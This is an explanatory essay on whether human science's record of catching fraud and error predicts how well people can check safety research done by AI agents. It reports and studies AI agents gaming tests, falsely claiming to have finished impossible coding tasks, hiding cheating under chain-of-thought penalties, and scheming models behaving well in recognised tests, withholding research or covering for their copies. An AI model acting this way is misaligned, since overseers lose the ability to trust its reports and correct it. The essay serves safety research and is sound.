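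A detection rate depends on the faults and on the check used to find them. The *BMJ*'s reviewers found about 30% of the planted errors, but they would have found fewer if the errors had been subtler, and probably more if they had spent a week with the patient records. The human rate carries over only if AI agents make similar faults and face similar checks. AI agents' faults may well be harder to catch, but the checks can be much stronger.

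### Why AI errors may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that research by AI agents could be dangerously misleading even if the agents are not scheming. Safety research involves many judgements that nobody can score reliably, such as what an experiment on a small model implies about a much larger one. Human researchers get these wrong too, but the paper gives five reasons why AI mistakes would be harder to find.

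One reason the human detection rate may not carry over to AI is that developers train agents on human approval. If reviewers mark down the errors they notice, training mainly removes those and leaves the ones they tend to miss. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Training then removes 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. In a worse case, the agent also learns to disguise its errors, and 50 of the 90 obvious ones come back in a subtle form.

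| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Training removes errors | 10 | 90 | 18 | 82 | 18% |
| Training also disguises errors | 10 | 140 | 23 | 127 | 15% |

The detection rate falls steeply whether training only removes errors or also disguises others. In the first case, reviewers miss fewer errors than before because there are fewer to miss, but in the second they miss more. The two detection rates are so similar that they would hardly help anyone tell which had happened.

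There is some evidence that training can disguise faults. In an experiment that the Anthropic researcher Joe Carlsmith cites in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), penalizing a model for bad intentions in its chain of thought hid its cheating without stopping it. Approval of research papers can also depend on things other than their quality. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study in which rewording papers without changing their content changed the scores that AI reviewers gave them. Neither result shows how many research errors training would hide from human reviewers.

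Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no person would make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the file name, it can tell what the test is for and may behave well for that reason. A reviewer checking the method and statistics could easily overlook the name. Models can also recognize authorship from subtle clues, so the wording of a test might reveal more to a model than to a person.

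The file name is a hypothetical example. Agent Laboratory's tendency to pick the first four benchmarks on a list may be a real one, since few scientists would choose benchmarks that way. But researchers easily found it after running the agent many times.

Another concern is that errors may be correlated across papers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes ten papers, each giving evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming. All ten rely on the "persona selection model", which is roughly the theory that training selects one of the many characters a language model can play. If that theory does not fit the successor, all ten papers could be misleading.

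Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the successor is scheming. Each paper would always clear an honest model and would clear a scheming model half the time. If the papers are independent, ten favourable results reduce the chance of scheming to about one in 4,100. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers would clear any model. After the same ten results, the chance of scheming is about one in 41, roughly a hundred times higher, and a thousand more papers with the same assumption would barely reduce it.

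The best evidence for correlated errors comes from AI systems that review work rather than produce it. All 11 systems in Litvak's test missed the same seven errors, and Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a finding that a panel of nine AI judges can be worth only about two independent votes. Agents that write research probably also share blind spots. Human reviewers share biases too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, so the question is how much worse the problem is with AI.

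AI agents can write more than human reviewers have time to read. Gusev and Bernal Neira set groups of agents to work in several areas of optimization and physical science, and within the first day of one run the agents had written more notes than the two researchers could read in a week. Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers under such pressure to read less carefully. A larger body of evidence can also contain more hidden connections between studies. It is less clear how far the detection rate falls as the workload grows.

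Finally, an agent might support a safety claim with concepts or arguments that people can't follow. Referees in mathematics had a similar problem with a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. They spent years on the proof and could not certify it, so a computer later checked it. A computer will rarely be able to check an argument that an AI system is safe in this way. For now, AI arguments that people can't follow are mostly a prediction. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that people could still read and understand what models produce.

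Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These results show that agents often misreport their work when they can't succeed honestly, but not that the misreporting is hard to catch. The developers caught it, and Bowkis and colleagues say many current errors are relatively easy to find. Their argument is mainly about what happens as the work becomes harder to verify.

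### Why AI research may be easier to check

The low detection rates in human science partly reflect how little effort goes into checking. A journal typically relies on two or three volunteers, who might spend several hours each on a paper and seldom see the data. Many papers get hardly any scrutiny after that. Kaurov and Oreskes point out that much published work is never or very rarely cited, so an error in it may survive because nobody relies on it enough to notice. A company could spend weeks checking a report that will decide whether it releases a model, and might catch far more errors than a journal does, even if they were just as subtle.

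The company also has more evidence to check, because it can rerun the code and keep every log. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, logs and code helped an auditor find faults that were almost invisible in the papers.

An AI developer can also test and change the agent. While developing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed training data that made the model much more likely to recognize when it was being tested. Leike reports that the final model recognized tests much less often and behaved much better. A university that discovers why a researcher became dishonest can't remove the cause from the researcher's past and try again.

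Some people want to automate safety research partly because they see no alternative. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, fears that humanity will otherwise be "left in the dust" by self-improving AI, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Supporters of automation still have to explain how anyone would check the AI's work.

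Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi partly because an ordinary person could hardly invent so much detail. The same alibi would be weak evidence if the suspect were superintelligent. Likewise, a manager's review might catch an employee's innocent bugs but miss bugs hidden on purpose, so the manager also needs some reason to trust the employee. Carlsmith thinks such reasons may be harder to find for AI than for a human colleague. But researchers could look for them by testing a model in a huge range of situations and studying how it works internally.

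How well the human detection rate carries over to AI depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith expects experiments on AI safety to be about as easy to evaluate as those in biology or physics, where people have a good record. Researchers can inspect a model's internals and repeat many experiments at computer speed, which biologists can't do with mice. For example, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents devise training methods to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the researchers had held back.

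Carlsmith is less confident about conceptual research, such as working out which dangers to prepare for. People check such research mainly by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy, and they often still disagree afterwards. A safety case also has a conceptual part, because somebody has to judge what many different experiments show together.

Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that researchers need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well, and don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. Leike argues that they could follow the model's work because they are experts in the same field. Leike also suggests having models replicate the most interesting hard-to-judge findings many times. That would expose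 a fluke or an invented number, but every replication could share the assumption that made the original misleading. Leike says that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on supervising hard tasks without clear answers.

In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), the safety researcher Joshua Clymer asks whether AI agents would be at least as capable and trustworthy as the human researchers they replace, who also make mistakes and seek their colleagues' approval. To test capability, a company could leave a year of safety research out of a model's training data and see whether the model rediscovers the results. To check a large body of work, people could sample it, ask whether the agents had considered a particular objection, and trace the answer to the logs.

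By Clymer's standard, the failures of human science make it easier to justify handing work to AI, because they lower the level of reliability AI has to beat. But Clymer also thinks the checks on AI should probably be much stricter than those on people, since we know much more about how people behave.

### Careless frauds and strategic systems

Known human frauds are a poor guide to a scheming system because careless fraud is easier to expose and so is overrepresented among known cases. Carlsmith notes that people's record of evaluating research in fields such as physics and biology "hasn't had to be robust to lots of active sabotage". A scheming model could prepare for checks that come months later and behave well in any test it recognized. It could also deliberately withhold good research. That would leave no false statement for a reviewer to find, and surveys of scientific fraud don't cover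 anything like it.

Careless fraud makes the human detection rate too high as an estimate for a scheming AI system, but weak checks make it too low. Suppose journals catch 10% of fraud. If a scheming system's planning divides that rate by five and a company's better checks multiply it by five, the two effects happen to cancel and the rate stays at 10%. Other plausible assumptions could give 1% or 50%.

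The human record is a better guide to unintentional errors than to deception. An AI agent can copy a number from the wrong run just as a graduate student can, and a reviewer who sees only the paper will miss both mistakes for the same reason. Even for these errors, the company can measure its own detection rate instead of borrowing one from human science, by planting such mistakes in its agents' reports and counting how many its checks find.

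### Motive and fear of punishment

Motives mainly affect how common fraud is. Scientists who fake results may want publications, grants or recognition, and others may refrain because they fear exposure, as the Dutch survey tentatively suggests.

AI agents have a rough counterpart to ambition, because training rewards outputs that score well. A model may therefore learn to fake success when it can't complete a task honestly, as in the tests with impossible coding tasks. A scientist whose experiment fails just before a grant application is under similar pressure, though the scientist wants the grant and the agent may have no goal beyond the task.

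Fear of punishment carries over less well. A 6% chance of exposure may deter a scientist from faking a paper, because their career is at risk. Even a 60% chance won't deter an AI agent whose goals don't extend beyond the task. The developer can retrain the model instead of relying on deterrence, but that may teach it to hide the behaviour. Exposure might well matter to a scheming model, because retraining could change its goals, but that might only lead it to wait until it was less likely to be caught.

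Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that although agents, unlike scientists, have no reputations to protect, people can easily measure how often an agent's work is right. They consider this better grounds for trust than a reputation, which people seldom test. The argument is convincing for ordinary mistakes, but a scheming agent could build up a good record on purpose.

Clymer suggests giving agents incentives, such as a digital currency they could earn by catching other agents' misbehaviour and later exchange for real money. Clymer considers this less reliable than other safeguards, partly because agents with the same goals might protect one another.

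Human science often depends on colleagues to report fraud. For example, three junior researchers who had taken no part in Diederik Stapel's fraud exposed it. But if a company asks one copy of a model to check another copy's work, the checker may be inclined to deceive in the same way as the author.

An average from a varied population is also hard to apply to copies of one model. If 2% of scientists have committed fraud, an institute with 1,000 scientists has about 20 offenders and 980 others who might notice. A thousand copies of one model in the same situation are much more likely to be nearly all honest or nearly all dishonest. Even with an accurate rate for scientists, a company would know very little about whether its copies were mostly honest or mostly dishonest.

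### Whether safety research gets time to correct itself

Science can progress despite undetected fraud and error because later work exposes many of the mistakes that matter, though this can take a long time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance through which 19th-century physicists believed light travelled. Physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a more recent case, the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, a theorem that researchers used widely for 13 years before someone found a gap in its proof. Others have since replaced the proof.

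Science corrects its errors best where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology. Correction may also fail if there are too many errors. *AI makes fraud scaleable* argues that science probably has an error threshold, like other complex systems that correct themselves, and that crossing it could lead to a sudden collapse. An inexperienced person can now produce a plausible fake paper, including the data, in minutes. But the argument relies on an analogy with systems such as self-replicating molecules, and nobody has a quantitative theory of how science corrects itself.

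Safety research may not get enough time for this process, because the first clear sign of a mistake could be serious harm from a deployed model. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, suggests that this lack of safe feedback could make safety research harder to automate than capabilities research. Carlsmith warns that a company may not get to try again after relying on a badly flawed safety case.

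AI development also moves much faster than scientific publishing. Journals typically take about two years to retract a faulty paper, while Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 six months later. At that pace, a correction that took two years would come four models later. A company that reruns its agents' work could find some errors within days, but it might miss an error in an assumption that all its tests shared.

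So far, safety researchers have been able to learn from deployed models. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 lied or cheated on coding tests, and developers found out without a catastrophe. Anthropic then changed its training. It measures progress with an AI auditor that tries to provoke misbehaviour and a separate model that judges the results. Leike reports that the models Anthropic released later in 2025 behaved much better by that measure.

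This kind of feedback works as long as failures do limited harm. Leike expects models to improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, but warns that current methods may stop working once people can't understand what a model is doing. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about that point, because researchers can reliably test their solutions only on models weaker than people. However much they learn from those models, they could still be wrong about the first one stronger than people.

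Self-correction also depends on researchers making different mistakes. In a reply to *Alignment is not solved*, Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, argues that science is trustworthy because separate groups work independently and criticize one another. That protection is much weaker if one model, or a few closely related ones, does most of the research. Pfau also says people can't rely on double-checking a few difficult judgements, because an agent makes dozens of them whenever it writes a program or decides what to plot.

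Companies can regain some independence by having models from different developers check one another, as Gusev and Bernal Neira did with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is unlikely to solve the whole problem, because the systems that missed the same seven errors in Litvak's test also came from several companies.

### Whether anyone can supervise capable AI researchers

Some people go further and doubt that anyone could supervise capable AI researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, comes close to this view in a comment on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*. Developers can train a model to solve problems when they can verify the solutions. But if they can't tell good alignment research from bad, Yudkowsky argues, the model will learn to exploit the flaws in their judgement. Suppose a funder wrongly believes that advanced AI is decades away, and gives prizes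 only to essays that say the risk is small. A model trained on the funder's decisions will learn to write reassuring essays instead of ones that point out the mistake.

Clymer replied that developers could proceed in small steps. A system that can do three months of a skilled researcher's work would help build and check one that can do six months of work, which would then help with one that can do twelve. If each step is small, Clymer thinks the main danger is that the next system only pretends to be safe during testing. Clymer expects researchers to get better at detecting this pretence, but Yudkowsky doubts that even the first system would be safe.

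Other commenters discussed what to do when a test reveals scheming. Training the model until it passes may only make it better at hiding. One commenter proposed using the test to choose between models instead. Suppose a developer produces 100 models by different methods, half of them scheming, and a test exposes 80% of the schemers without flagging any honest models. Discarding every model that fails leaves 50 honest models and 10 schemers, so the share of schemers falls from a half to a sixth. The share stays at a half if the developer instead trains all 100 to pass and the training only teaches concealment.

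Selection has its own weakness, because the ten remaining schemers are the ones the test can't detect, and running it again may not expose any of them. The developer would need a different test, which might not help if it measured the same thing in a slightly different way.

A low detection rate under weak checks sets no upper limit for strong ones, so human science doesn't show that supervision is impossible. At *Anaesthesia*, the share of submitted trials in which Carlisle found false data rose from 4% to 29% after the journal began to ask for patient data routinely. Much of the increase probably came from better detection rather than more fraud. In at least one kind of research, supervision works however capable or deceptive the author is, because a sound proof checker rejects every invalid proof.

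Catching most careless faults doesn't guarantee catching any strategic ones. A company might catch 95% of its agents' copying mistakes and none of their deliberate sabotage. Experiments in which models deliberately sabotage research and people or other models try to catch them are therefore much better evidence on this point than the history of human fraud.

The case for pessimism is strongest for research that people can't check by experiment or proof. Carlsmith argues that if a developer can't rule out scheming, tests of the agent's behaviour lose much of their value, because the agent could manipulate the results. The developer then has to rely on checking the work itself, which is hardest when the work is a judgement about whether all the evidence shows that the next system is safe.
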